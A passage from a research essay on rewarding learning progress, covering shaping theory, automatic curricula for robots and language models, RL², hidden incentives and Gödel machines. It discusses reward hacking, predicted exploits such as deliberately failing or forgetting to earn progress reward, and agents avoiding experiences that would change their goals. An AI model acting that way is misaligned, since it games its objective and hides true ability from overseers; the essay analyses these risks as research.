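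For competence to be a potential, the state must therefore include the learner itself, either as its current weights or as the history that produced them. The theorem's guarantee then covers policies over these larger states. Such a policy determines how the arm learns, including what it practises and when it stops, whereas an ordinary policy determines only how it moves.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) worked out a theory of this kind in *BAMDP Shaping*. Their states combine the physical situation with the agent's history of observations, actions and rewards, so a learning algorithm counts as a policy. They proved that adding potential-based rewards over these states never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

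Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea with a system that trains other learners. Each learner had ten pulls on two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, without knowing which was which. The training system received an extra reward based on how often the learner pulled the first lever to pay out. When they used the number of pulls directly, the system settled on learners that stuck with this lever even if it was the 10% lever and had paid out by luck. When they used the same number as a potential, the system found good learners faster than it did without the extra reward and still arrived at the best strategy. Like a competence reward, the direct version encourages an agent to repeat whatever has already worked.

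The remaining condition concerns how the rewards add up. Researchers usually define LP as C(t + 1) − C(t), but with discounting the theorem requires γC(t + 1) − C(t). The difference matters a lot for an arm whose competence rises from 0 to 0.9 in a single step and stays there. With γ at 0.99, the theorem's formula gives a reward of 0.891 for that step and −0.009 for every later step, because 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 is −0.009. The discounted losses add up to exactly 0.891, so the total reward for becoming competent is zero. Under the usual definition, the total is 0.9.

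This calculation follows from the theorem, though Lidayan and colleagues do not apply the theorem to competence. The usual form of signed LP therefore adds a final reason to improve, worth up to 1 per goal. The theorem's form adds none, and at most reduces the time the agent takes to find the best way of learning. Without discounting, the theorem has the same result because it requires the potential to be zero at the end, which cancels everything the agent earned by improving. In the earlier model of the stopping point, the agent kept its final reward for each unit of capability, so it ended with a surplus.

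If an agent has no task and its only reward is LP in the theorem's form, it earns the same total however it behaves, so it has no reason to practise. Agents that practise for LP alone therefore need either the usual definition of LP or a short-sighted rule that picks whatever is improving fastest now.

Lidayan and colleagues also proved that an extra reward will eventually stop distorting ordinary policies, the kind that tell the arm how to move, if the reward's potential has an upper limit and never falls. Competence has an upper limit but can fall, so a designer could instead use the agent's *best competence so far*, which never falls. An arm whose competence fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and then recovered would earn no reward for the recovery, because it had not beaten its record. But it would not be penalized for forgetting either, and the reward would not draw its attention to a fading skill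 as absolute LP does. One unusually good measurement could also raise the record above the agent's real ability.

An experiment by Lidayan and colleagues compares rewards for a level, a change and a record, although the quantity is a car's position rather than its competence. In the Mountain Car task, a car starts in a valley and must first climb the opposite slope to build up enough momentum to reach a goal. Each step costs 1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. They averaged the results of each version over ten runs:

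- When the extra reward was the car's current distance from the bottom, the car climbed further early in training but later learned to avoid the goal, so that it could go on collecting the reward.
- When the reward was the change in distance, in potential-based form, the best policy remained the best, but the reward did not help the car learn. This may be because the car lost reward each time it rolled back.
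- When the potential was the greatest distance so far, smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky climbs, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid it.

The car that avoided the goal was exploiting its reward, much like an arm that keeps touching its easiest target. Rewarding change removed the exploit but also penalised a retreat the car needed. Learners can face the same difficulty. Someone who changes a bad tennis grip, for example, often plays worse for a while. Signed LP would penalise the change until the new grip began to improve their play, and a short-sighted agent might never attempt it.

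In the bicycle and car examples, agents exploited badly designed rewards for physical progress. Forestier and colleagues, Colas and colleagues, and Lidayan and colleagues report no agent that collected LP by deliberately forgetting and relearning a skill, or by hiding its ability at the start, so these exploits are so far only predictions from the formulas. This is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it, because some of the systems had little opportunity. The humanoid robot, for example, stored its past attempts and reused whichever came closest to its current goal, so it could hardly forget on purpose. An agent can exploit LP in these ways only if the part that receives the reward can also influence what the system forgets or how well it performs when measured.

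## How goal-exploration and curriculum algorithms use learning progress

Working systems use learning progress mostly to choose what a learner practises next. An *automatic curriculum* is a procedure that makes this choice using data on how the learning is going. It has to find goals that the learner can currently learn, usually without advance information about which are easy, hard or impossible. Random choice is the natural baseline because it needs no measurements, and it did surprisingly well in several experiments.

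### A robot that explores by setting goals

Forestier and colleagues call their procedure an *intrinsically motivated goal exploration process*. Their humanoid robot, with its two joysticks, went through the following loop 5,000 times in about ten hours:

1. The software notes where the movable objects are.
2. It chooses one object and a random goal for it, which is a path for that object to follow over five seconds.
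3. It searches its memory for the past movement that came closest to producing this path from a similar starting position, and usually varies the movement slightly at random.
4. The robot makes the movement, and the software records what happens to all 15 objects in the scene.
5. The software scores the attempt by the distance between the intended path and the actual one.
6. If it left out the random variation, it uses the score to update its estimate of progress for that object.
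7. It stores the movement with all its results and uses the progress estimates to choose the next object.

Because the software records every object, the humanoid can learn about one goal from a failed attempt at another. In this way, easy goals led to harder ones. When the humanoid pursued goals for its own hand, it moved the left joystick in about 10% of attempts but almost never touched the right one. When it pursued goals for the left joystick, it reached the right joystick about 5% of the time. The right joystick controlled a small toy robot, which could hit a ball to set off lights and sounds. When the humanoid pursued goals for the right joystick, it moved the toy robot about 15% of the time.

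Forestier and colleagues compared this procedure with four others by measuring how much of each object's range of positions the robot explored. A robot that moved at random reached many hand positions but hardly moved anything else. A robot with goals only for the ball did no better, because it kept trying to move the ball before it could work the joysticks. A fixed, hand-designed sequence of objects succeeded in some runs, but in others the robot ran out of time before discovering the next object.

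The robot guided by learning progress did much better than all of these, but so did a robot that chose its objects at random. The two explored about equally well, and only they discovered the light and the sound. Random choice worked this well even though the robot could not control eight of the 15 objects. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from having many goals and reusing the results. With only three runs of each version, the experiment might not have detected a small advantage for learning progress.

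### How CURIOUS chooses what to practise

The humanoid stored its movements in a list. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to a neural network, which generalises better than a list but can forget what it has learned. The system, also called CURIOUS, controls a simulated arm at a table with two cubes. It groups its goals into *modules*, such as reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, placing a cube at a point in space and stacking the cubes.

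In about one episode in ten, the arm tests itself on a random module. Its competence on a module is its success rate over the last 300 tests, and its learning progress is that rate minus the rate over the 300 tests before. If there are N modules, the probability of choosing module i for practice is

P(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

where ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose there are three modules with absolute LP of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and ε is 0.2. The random share gives each module 0.067. The remaining 0.8 goes to the first two modules in proportion to their progress, which adds 0.6 and 0.2. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Colas and colleagues set ε to 0.4, which would make them 0.58, 0.28 and 0.13. The random share keeps up some practice on modules without measurable progress, which the arm may have mastered or may not yet be able to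 do at all.

CURIOUS also uses these probabilities to decide which past experience the network learns from. If the arm knocks a cube while reaching for a point, the system can reuse that episode to train the network to push.

In the five runs that Colas and colleagues show, the arm always learned to reach first and to push second, while the order of placing and stacking varied. In one run, it began to get worse at placing after about 80,000 episodes. Absolute learning progress on that module rose, and the arm went back to practising it.

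Colas and colleagues could not cause forgetting on demand, so they tested recovery by shifting the arm's perceived position of one cube. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for a version that chose modules at random. They also added modules for pushing cubes that the arm could not reach. The advantage over random choice grew with the number of these impossible modules. This is probably because, with four possible modules and seven impossible ones, 64% of practice under random choice goes to goals the arm can never achieve.

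Whether learning progress helps depends on how it is measured. Colas and colleagues mention an earlier method that measured progress from errors in the network's predictions of future reward and did no better than choosing goals at random.

### When noise looks like progress

When a fan made the robot arm hit a target only half the time, chance alone looked like progress in absolute LP. If the true success rate is p and each measurement uses n attempts, the standard error of the difference between two measurements, which is the typical size of the error, is

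√(2p(1 − p)/n)

When learning progress is measured as the difference between two success rates, its standard error is about 0.16 if the success rate is near 0.5 and each measurement uses 20 attempts. With 300 attempts per measurement, as in CURIOUS, the standard error is about 0.04. Each measurement needs about 200 attempts for a real gain of 0.1 to be twice the standard error.

Suppose the arm has three targets, all with success rates near 0.5, and measures each with 20 attempts. Its true success rate rises by 0.1 on the first target and stays the same on the others. On average, the measured absolute LP is about 0.15 for the first target and 0.13 for each of the others. A rule that divides practice in proportion to absolute LP would therefore give the improving target only slightly more practice than each of the others.

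Using more attempts to estimate learning progress can cause a long delay. In CURIOUS with four modules, each module is tested only about once every 40 episodes. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates lag, so the arm keeps practising modules it has mastered and is slow to detect that a new one has become learnable.

The noise also depends on difficulty. It is zero for goals that the arm always or never achieves, and greatest for those it achieves half the time. For a goal on which the success rate is not changing, measured absolute LP averages roughly 1.1 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A noisy measure of progress therefore favours goals of medium difficulty, whether or not the learner is improving on them. This bias may be useful, since learning is often fast at medium difficulty. But when absolute LP beats random choice, some of the advantage may come from the bias rather than from measuring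 progress. Colas and colleagues compared CURIOUS with random choice but not with a rule that simply prefers medium difficulty. With 300 tests per measurement their noise was small, so the bias probably explains little of their result.

### Teachers and students

A curriculum algorithm can also be separate from the learner. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), a program called the teacher picks tasks for a second program, the student, and receives only the student's scores. The teacher's reward is the change in score since the student last practised the same task. As with signed LP, these changes add up to the total improvement, so a teacher that maximises them also maximises the final scores across all tasks.

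Matiisen and colleagues tried four ways to cope with noisy scores:

- keep a running average of the changes in score on each task
- have the student practise one task several times in a row, and fit a line through the scores
- fit a line through the last few scores on each task, whenever the student obtained them
- draw one recent change at random for each task, and pick the task with the largest

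The last method doesn't need to set aside a share of choices to be random, because its sampling already adds randomness. No method was best in every experiment, but nearly all of them worked better in the addition experiments when the teacher used the absolute value of learning progress, which sent the student back to tasks it was forgetting.

In those experiments, a neural network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. When the tasks differed only in the maximum number of digits, the teacher beat both random choice and the best hand-made curriculum. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and random choice was competitive. A second experiment used Minecraft mazes with walls and lava between rooms. A student that practised only on the hardest maze learned nothing, and one that practised on a random mixture learned slowly. The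 teacher did about as well as a hand-made curriculum. Matiisen and colleagues ran each version only three times, so these comparisons are rough.

This teacher needs a fixed list of tasks so that it can keep records for each. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) deals with obstacle courses that vary continuously, so the student never meets exactly the same course twice. The student is a simulated walker, and the teacher sets the height and spacing of the stumps in its way. After each episode, the teacher finds the most similar earlier course and measures learning progress as the absolute difference between the student's scores on the two courses.

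The teacher then uses a statistical method called a Gaussian mixture model to sort the last 250 courses into clusters with similar settings and similar progress. It usually picks a cluster with probability proportional to its average progress and draws the next course from it, but it chooses one course in five at random. Portelas and colleagues call the method ALP-GMM, where ALP stands for "absolute learning progress".

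They ran it 32 times with each of three walkers and counted how many of 50 test courses the walker mastered:

- A walker with short legs mastered 14.9% of the courses, significantly more than with random courses. A hand-made curriculum did better still, at over 20%, because its designers knew where the few feasible courses were.
- With a standard walker, ALP-GMM beat random courses and the hand-made curriculum. The hand-made curriculum had moved on to the hardest courses and stayed there, so the walker forgot the easier ones.
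- A four-legged walker mastered nearly all the courses with ALP-GMM, and did so just as quickly with random ones.

Random choice is enough when the learner can master almost everything it meets, but measuring progress helps when much of the practice would otherwise be wasted. Portelas and colleagues tested this by raising the maximum stump height from 3 to 5 units, which added many impossible courses. The share of the original test courses mastered fell from 39.6% to 34.3% with ALP-GMM, from 32.1% to 20.5% with an older method that divides the range of courses into boxes and compares the learner's progress in each, and from 18.2% to 12.6% with random choice. The older method was less reliable in general, and it did worse than random choice in some artificial tests with three or four adjustable settings.

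ALP-GMM compares only two episodes at a time and averages within clusters to remove the noise. If the score were binary, two attempts at a goal with a fixed success rate p would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average "progress" would measure only difficulty. The walkers' scores were finer than success or failure, so the formula does not apply to them exactly, but it raises the question of whether a teacher could measure difficulty instead.

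### Choosing problems by difficulty

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, did this for *environment design*, in which an algorithm chooses the levels, such as mazes, on which an agent trains. They score each level by

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's current success rate. The score is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9, and at most 0.25, at a success rate of 0.5. One justification is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product resembles expected improvement. Rutherford and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this is exactly right in two simple learning settings.

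The score takes less computation than learning progress because it needs one measurement per level instead of two at different times. It is also less sensitive to noise near a success rate of 0.5, where the score is highest, since mistaking 0.5 for 0.4 only changes the score from 0.25 to 0.24.

Most earlier methods in environment design tried to choose levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance. The best possible performance is usually unknown, so these methods approximated regret. Rutherford and colleagues tested two of the approximations in a robot navigation task, on 2,500 levels spread evenly over all success rates. One had no correlation with p(1 − p) and the other only a weak one. Both gave high scores to many levels the agent could already solve, which wasted much of the training.

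Rutherford and colleagues' own method runs the current agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). It then trains the agent on a mixture of these levels and new random ones, and repeats the search at intervals. They report that it beat training on random levels and the leading regret-based methods in four sets of tasks, including on each agent's own worst levels. The extra runs are practical because the simulators are very fast, but they would take much longer on a physical robot. None of the competing methods measured learning progress, so the experiments do not show whether p(1 − p) or learning progress is the better measure.

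Learning progress and p(1 − p) differ most on goals that stay at medium difficulty. The target in front of the fan gets the highest possible p(1 − p) score forever, although its true learning progress is zero. Portelas and colleagues raised this objection to difficulty-based methods in general. However, an algorithm can benefit from this difference only if it measures progress accurately enough to detect it.

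*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reports that its method outperformed teacher algorithms guided by progress alone. The method also estimates progress, but it favours tasks that the student is ready to learn and has not yet mastered. On the addition of decimal numbers, it needed significantly fewer examples than two of the best teachers of Matiisen and colleagues, whichever way it estimated progress. In a set of maze tasks with obstacles, a student guided by an improved version of their teacher never obtained a positive return on any task. Tasks on which the student has not yet had any success provide no guidance to a teacher that relies on progress alone.

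### Curricula for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar methods to language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems and puzzles. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the training problems into categories, such as levels of difficulty, and keeps a running score for each. The model practises higher-scoring categories more often. This method is close to the simplest teacher of Matiisen and colleagues, but its score is not calculated from a change in performance.

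It comes from the *advantage*, a number that the training algorithm already computes. The model answers the same problem several times, and the advantage of an answer is how far its reward lies above or below the average for that problem, in standard deviations. Answers with a larger absolute advantage tend to change the model more. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model succeeds with probability p, a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one −p/√(p(1 − p)). The average absolute advantage is therefore

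p × (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.6 when it succeeds 90% of the time. Apart from a constant, the formula is the same as the one for apparent progress from noise alone. Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC) therefore rewards a category for being of medium difficulty, and would keep doing so even if the model had stopped improving on it.

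Chen and colleagues compared SEC with a random order and an easy-to-hard order, using two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Zebra puzzles are logic puzzles about who owns what, and in ARC-1D the model must find the rule behind some strings of numbers. The models trained on the easier levels of these three tasks, and the table gives their accuracy on a harder level they had not practised. AIME24 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

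| Test | Model size | Random order | Easy to hard | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 3 billion | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% |
| Countdown | 7 billion | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra puzzles | 3 billion | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Zebra puzzles | 7 billion | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 3 billion | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% |
| ARC-1D | 7 billion | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME24 | 3 billion | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% |
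| AIME24 | 7 billion | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

SEC came first in six of the eight comparisons, but the larger model did better with a random order on Countdown and ARC-1D. Chen and colleagues report a 33% relative improvement for the smaller model on AIME24, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than one more correct answer per attempt at the whole set. The models were also small, so it is unclear whether much stronger ones would benefit as much.

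### What theory says about automatic curricula

Two papers from 2026 prove that a learner can need far fewer resources if it chooses its own problems. The first, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), studies a model that learns from worked solutions, which are hard to obtain, and can easily check its own answers. The usual method collects a worked solution for every problem. The paper's method first checks which problems the model gets wrong and requests solutions for only some of those. It trains a new model on these solutions, combines the answers of all the models so far, and repeats. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so a few rounds are enough for high accuracy.

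Let d measure the complexity of the set of models the learner is choosing from, and let ε be its allowed error rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of worked solutions the learner needs falls from d/ε to d. If d is 100 and the target accuracy is 99%, it needs 100 solutions instead of 10,000. It still needs as many problems as before, but it can deal with most of them by checking its own answers.

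For reinforcement learning, the number of answers the model has to generate depends on a quantity C, which is larger the more rarely the starting model produces correct reasoning. Choosing problems by the model's own errors reduces this number from Cd/ε to Cd + d/ε. With the same d and ε and a C of 1,000, it falls from 10 million to 110,000. These figures only illustrate how the number of answers grows and do not predict the reduction in a real training run.

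The method uses current errors and never measures progress. It doesn't need to, because Rajaraman and colleagues assume that some model in the set answers every problem correctly. That excludes targets like the one in front of the fan, which a learner guided by its errors would practise forever. They also assume that the checker is always right. Training stops when the learner reaches the accuracy its designer asked for.

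The second paper, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), studies a learner that creates its own practice problems by cutting long calculations into short stretches. These calculations repeat the same step many times, such as adding a thousand numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The learner practises on the stretches and then joins them together. To label every step of a calculation with T steps, a teacher must supply T intermediate results. With the right choice of stretches, the number of results the teacher must supply grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

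In reinforcement learning, this approach lets a weak model get started. A model that performs each step correctly 99% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a thousand steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward on the full problem. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the starting model only needs a reasonable chance of completing the short stretches. Their proof requires that the result of each step contain everything needed for the next, and that the steps involve no randomness. It does not yet cover the language models that inspired it, because they normally use all their earlier text and generate words partly at random.

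## Which part of a system is rewarded for improvement

Most systems that measure learning progress (LP) do not reward the acting policy for it. In *curriculum-level LP*, used by CURIOUS and ALP-GMM, progress determines what the learner practises next, but the learner is rewarded for reaching a target or crossing an obstacle course. In *agent-level LP*, progress is part of the acting policy's return, so training reinforces the actions that led to an improvement.

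*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes a typical design in which one part draws a goal at the start of each episode and a separate policy pursues it. A robot arm's policy learns the same way whether the software chose a target because the arm was improving on it or a factory owner typed it in.

Suppose the arm's success rate on a target rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The selector records progress of 0.1, while the policy still earns 1 for each hit. If the arm missed on purpose and then recovered, absolute LP would go up both times, but the policy would lose reward with every miss. The selector could still cause forgetting by neglecting a target for a while. CURIOUS and ALP-GMM don't plan that far ahead, because they favour whatever has shown progress recently.

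### Four conditions for a learned drive

Training puts direct pressure on a policy to seek its own improvement when four conditions hold together:

1. Progress is part of the policy's reward.
2. The policy's return spans several learning updates.
3. The policy's actions affect what it learns.
4. The policy can represent its own competence.

If the arm's policy is rewarded only for hits, improvement increases its return only through the extra hits it brings. How far ahead the return extends matters because the benefits of practice come later. Suppose the software updates the policy after every ten episodes of fifty actions, and an awkward movement now will help only after the next update. If the return stops at the end of the episode, the movement gets no credit for the improvement. Even if the return continued across episodes, a discount factor of 0.99 per action would shrink a reward 500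 actions away to about 0.7% of its value.

A policy influences what it learns if it generates its own training data, and more so if it also picks its targets, but not if it learns from a fixed set of recordings. The policy also needs some record of its own results, because the arm's joint angles and fingertip position do not show how skilled it is. Without one, it could at best acquire a habit of favouring certain targets, which would stop earning reward once the arm had mastered them.

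An agent without a reward for progress may still seek to improve as a means to its task, provided the other conditions hold.

### An agent that learns within a trial

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent of this kind. Its policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a signal when an episode ends. A *trial* consists of several episodes in one environment, such as a particular maze. The network keeps its internal state throughout a trial and resets it before the next one.

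An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over whole trials. Within a trial the weights stay fixed, and all the learning happens in the internal state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective creates an implicit need to explore quickly, because what the agent learns in early episodes raises its reward in later ones. In the maze, the best strategy is to search efficiently during the first episode and then go straight to the target.

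Duan and colleagues also tested the agent on levers with unknown chances of paying out. With five levers and ten pulls, it averaged 6.7 payouts, as many as the best hand-designed algorithm, while random pulling averaged 5.0. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it averaged 439, against 464 for a method based on the mathematically optimal solution. The same network matched that method when they trained it to imitate the method's choices, so the shortfall came from the slow algorithm rather than a limit on what the network could represent.

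RL² therefore learns how to learn, but only as a means to doing its task. Trying an unfamiliar lever is worthwhile only if enough pulls remain to use the information, so this self-improvement has a stopping point. In randomly generated environments with ten episodes per trial, the agent scored 156 against 150 for the best alternative, and Duan and colleagues think it did so by exploring less and acting sooner on what it had learned.

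If engineers replaced the task reward with the change in success rate between episodes, the same design would meet all four conditions. Like signed learning progress, this reward would also give the system an incentive to hide its initial ability, in this case by failing on purpose in the first episode.

The table compares RL² with other designs. A *bandit* here is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among goals and learns from the progress each choice brings.

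| Design | Progress in its reward | Return spans updates | Actions affect learning | Represents competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit over goals | Yes | No, it follows recent progress | Yes | Yes, the learner's |
| Policy practising those goals | No | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
| Schmidhuber's curious controller | Yes, in prediction | Yes, if later rewards count | Yes | Only in a separate module |
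| RL² | No | Yes, within a trial | Yes | It can, in its internal state |
| Language model as proposer and solver | An estimate of it | Usually not | Yes | Possibly |

Schmidhuber's controller comes close to being rewarded for self-improvement, but it is rewarded for better predictions, not greater competence. In self-play systems such as Absolute Zero, one language model both sets problems and solves them. Its reward for setting a problem usually depends on how often it can solve that problem before learning from it. The model gets no extra reward for setting a problem that prepares it for harder ones.

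### How an outer training loop can lengthen the horizon

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a policy trained only for immediate reward may still learn to give up reward now to influence its future, depending on the whole training procedure. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by its own earlier behaviour. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

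In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. The discount factor is 0, so only the immediate reward counts and defection is the best choice. An agent trained with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them, learned to defect.

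They then added *population-based training*, in which many agents learn in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of high-scoring agents and varies settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but the agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals.

Krueger and colleagues found evidence for two causes. One is that an outer loop can evaluate agents over a longer period than the inner algorithm does. When the outer loop maximised the sum of rewards over each interval, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

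Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, probably because an agent that cooperates now tends to have cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit when the outer loop measures it. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent mostly cooperated, although this happened only with an artificial starting memory.

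They also simulated a news service in which recommendations changed what users liked and how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders trained with and without it were equally accurate, it produced extra change only if they were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

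To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to near-normal levels in most of the simple tests but did not help in the news service.

A policy's practice is part of the data it influences, though Krueger and colleagues did not study learning progress. Suppose engineers train a hundred copies of the robot arm for immediate hits and replace the worst copies with the best ones every night. Copies that try awkward but instructive movements may score slightly fewer hits today but rank higher tomorrow because of what they learned. If the engineers ranked the copies by absolute LP instead, they would favour arms that forget skills and relearn them, even though no arm receives LP as a reward. It is unknown how strong such effects would be in a real robot. The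 incentive was unusually easy to learn in the prisoner's dilemma because a single number described the whole policy.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

A policy that earns reward for progress need not have progress as its goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what training selects a system for from what the system itself pursues, if anything. A network may contain only habits, or it may search for actions that score well on an objective of its own. Because training evaluates only the network's outputs, any objective that produces good outputs in training can survive.

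"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a cleaning robot whose learned objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well in training, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A robot arm rewarded for learning progress would be doing much the same if it forgot a skill in order to relearn it.

Hubinger and colleagues expect internal search to be more useful when tasks are many and varied, since training would otherwise have to tune habits for each task separately. An agent with a large goal space faces many varied tasks. They think goals that extend beyond the next weight update are most likely where training encourages them, for instance because actions have permanent effects across episodes. A return that spans several updates would also encourage such goals. They call the whole analysis speculative, though they considered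 work like RL² the closest existing research had come to producing internal search.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents will probably not make reward their main goal. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish is mostly processing facts about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so it comes to care about those. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward, it has no particular reason to press it. Turner has since limited the argument to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the environment.

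In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expected training to favour reward-seeking. He doubted that an agent would learn to value the task instead unless reward and task coincided perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, answered that the two might coincide well enough early in training for the agent to start wanting the task done, and that once it understood its situation, it could avoid experiences that would change what it wanted.

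Rewarding progress strengthens Christiano's argument in one respect. The arm gets no more reward for a target once it has mastered it, so an arm that had merely come to like certain targets would soon get no reward from them. If training continues and the policy can represent its own competence, training should favour policies that track where they are improving. Such a policy might still be indifferent to the reward signal, as Turner expects, and value getting better at things the way his robot values putting rubbish away, which would already be a drive to self-improvement.

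A reply in a later online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that even model-free training can produce an agent that optimises reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network without memory learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the levers are swapped after training has stopped. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and has met such swaps in training, might switch after five failures with no change in its weights, because training has built a second learning algorithm inside it.

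RL² confirms that training can build such algorithms. But in a two-lever problem, getting reward is the whole task, so the example cannot show whether the agent would choose the reward or the task if they conflicted.

Turner had not analysed language models that are trained on text before reinforcement learning. That text includes discussion of reward and self-improvement, so reinforcement learning could strengthen the models' existing reasoning about both.

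### Designs that leave room for the drive

When a bandit chooses goals for a policy, only the bandit is rewarded for learning progress, even though it can do nothing except choose the next goal and the policy can do much more. A learned drive to self-improvement is more likely in a single policy that remembers its results, chooses what to practice and is rewarded for progress across many updates. CURIOUS, ALP-GMM and RL² each lack at least one of these features.

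A language model that sets its own problems chooses its practice and may have some sense of what it can solve, but it lacks an incentive to improve. Developers could add one by rewarding the proposer for the solver's measured gains over the next several updates. They could also add one unintentionally by repeatedly keeping whichever version of the model had improved most. Either change could give the model a drive to improve but wouldn't guarantee it, and developers would need behavioural tests to tell a drive from a habit.

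The effect a drive could have after training depends on whether the system still learns. According to *Two notions of a goal*, after deployment an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions, whereas a continual learner also keeps adjusting what it aims at. A policy with frozen weights could still improve as RL² does, by gathering information in its internal state, but it would lose those gains whenever the state was reset.

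## Gödel machines and PowerPlay: self-improvement written into the objective

A program that can rewrite all of its own code can make its improvements last, unlike a policy with frozen weights, but it needs a way to tell good rewrites from bad ones. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber proposed that the program accept a rewrite only after finding a mathematical proof that it is good. In 2011 he proposed PowerPlay, a procedure that invents its own tasks and accepts any change that adds a new skill without losing old ones. PowerPlay in its basic form has no goal except to improve, whereas a Gödel machine improves itself to serve a goal that its user supplies.

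### A program that proves its rewrites useful

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One is a problem solver, such as an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs. The user also supplies a *utility function*, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until its last time step T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it may assume. They describe the hardware, the resources each computation uses, the utility function, whatever the user knows about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The machine can contain a description of its own code without circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

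The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof, until it proves a *target theorem*:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep searching)

The machine then makes the switch if it can still do so by time t. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a Gödel machine controls the cup-stacking arm, and its proof searcher finds a way to make one of the machine's subroutines run twice as fast. The change takes a second and the arm will work for years, so the proof that the change is worthwhile may be short. The searcher only has to prove that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility.

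Schmidhuber's optimality theorem justifies accepting the first provable improvement even though a better one might turn up later. The value of continuing to search already includes every rewrite the searcher would go on to find and adopt. If switching now is worth 110 and searching for another week would lead to a rewrite worth 120, after accounting for the delay, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. If waiting is worth only 105, the machine can switch as soon as it has a proof. The comparison also includes any further rewrites the new code would make, so the machine needs no separate check on how well its successor will improve itself.

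The theorem that such a switch is "globally optimal" means only that, given the axioms, switching now is better than waiting for the present searcher to find something else. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the new code is the best possible program.

### What proof costs

The machine's proofs are reliable only if its axioms are accurate. If the axioms leave out motor wear, the machine could prove that a rewrite is beneficial even though it would burn out the arm's motors.

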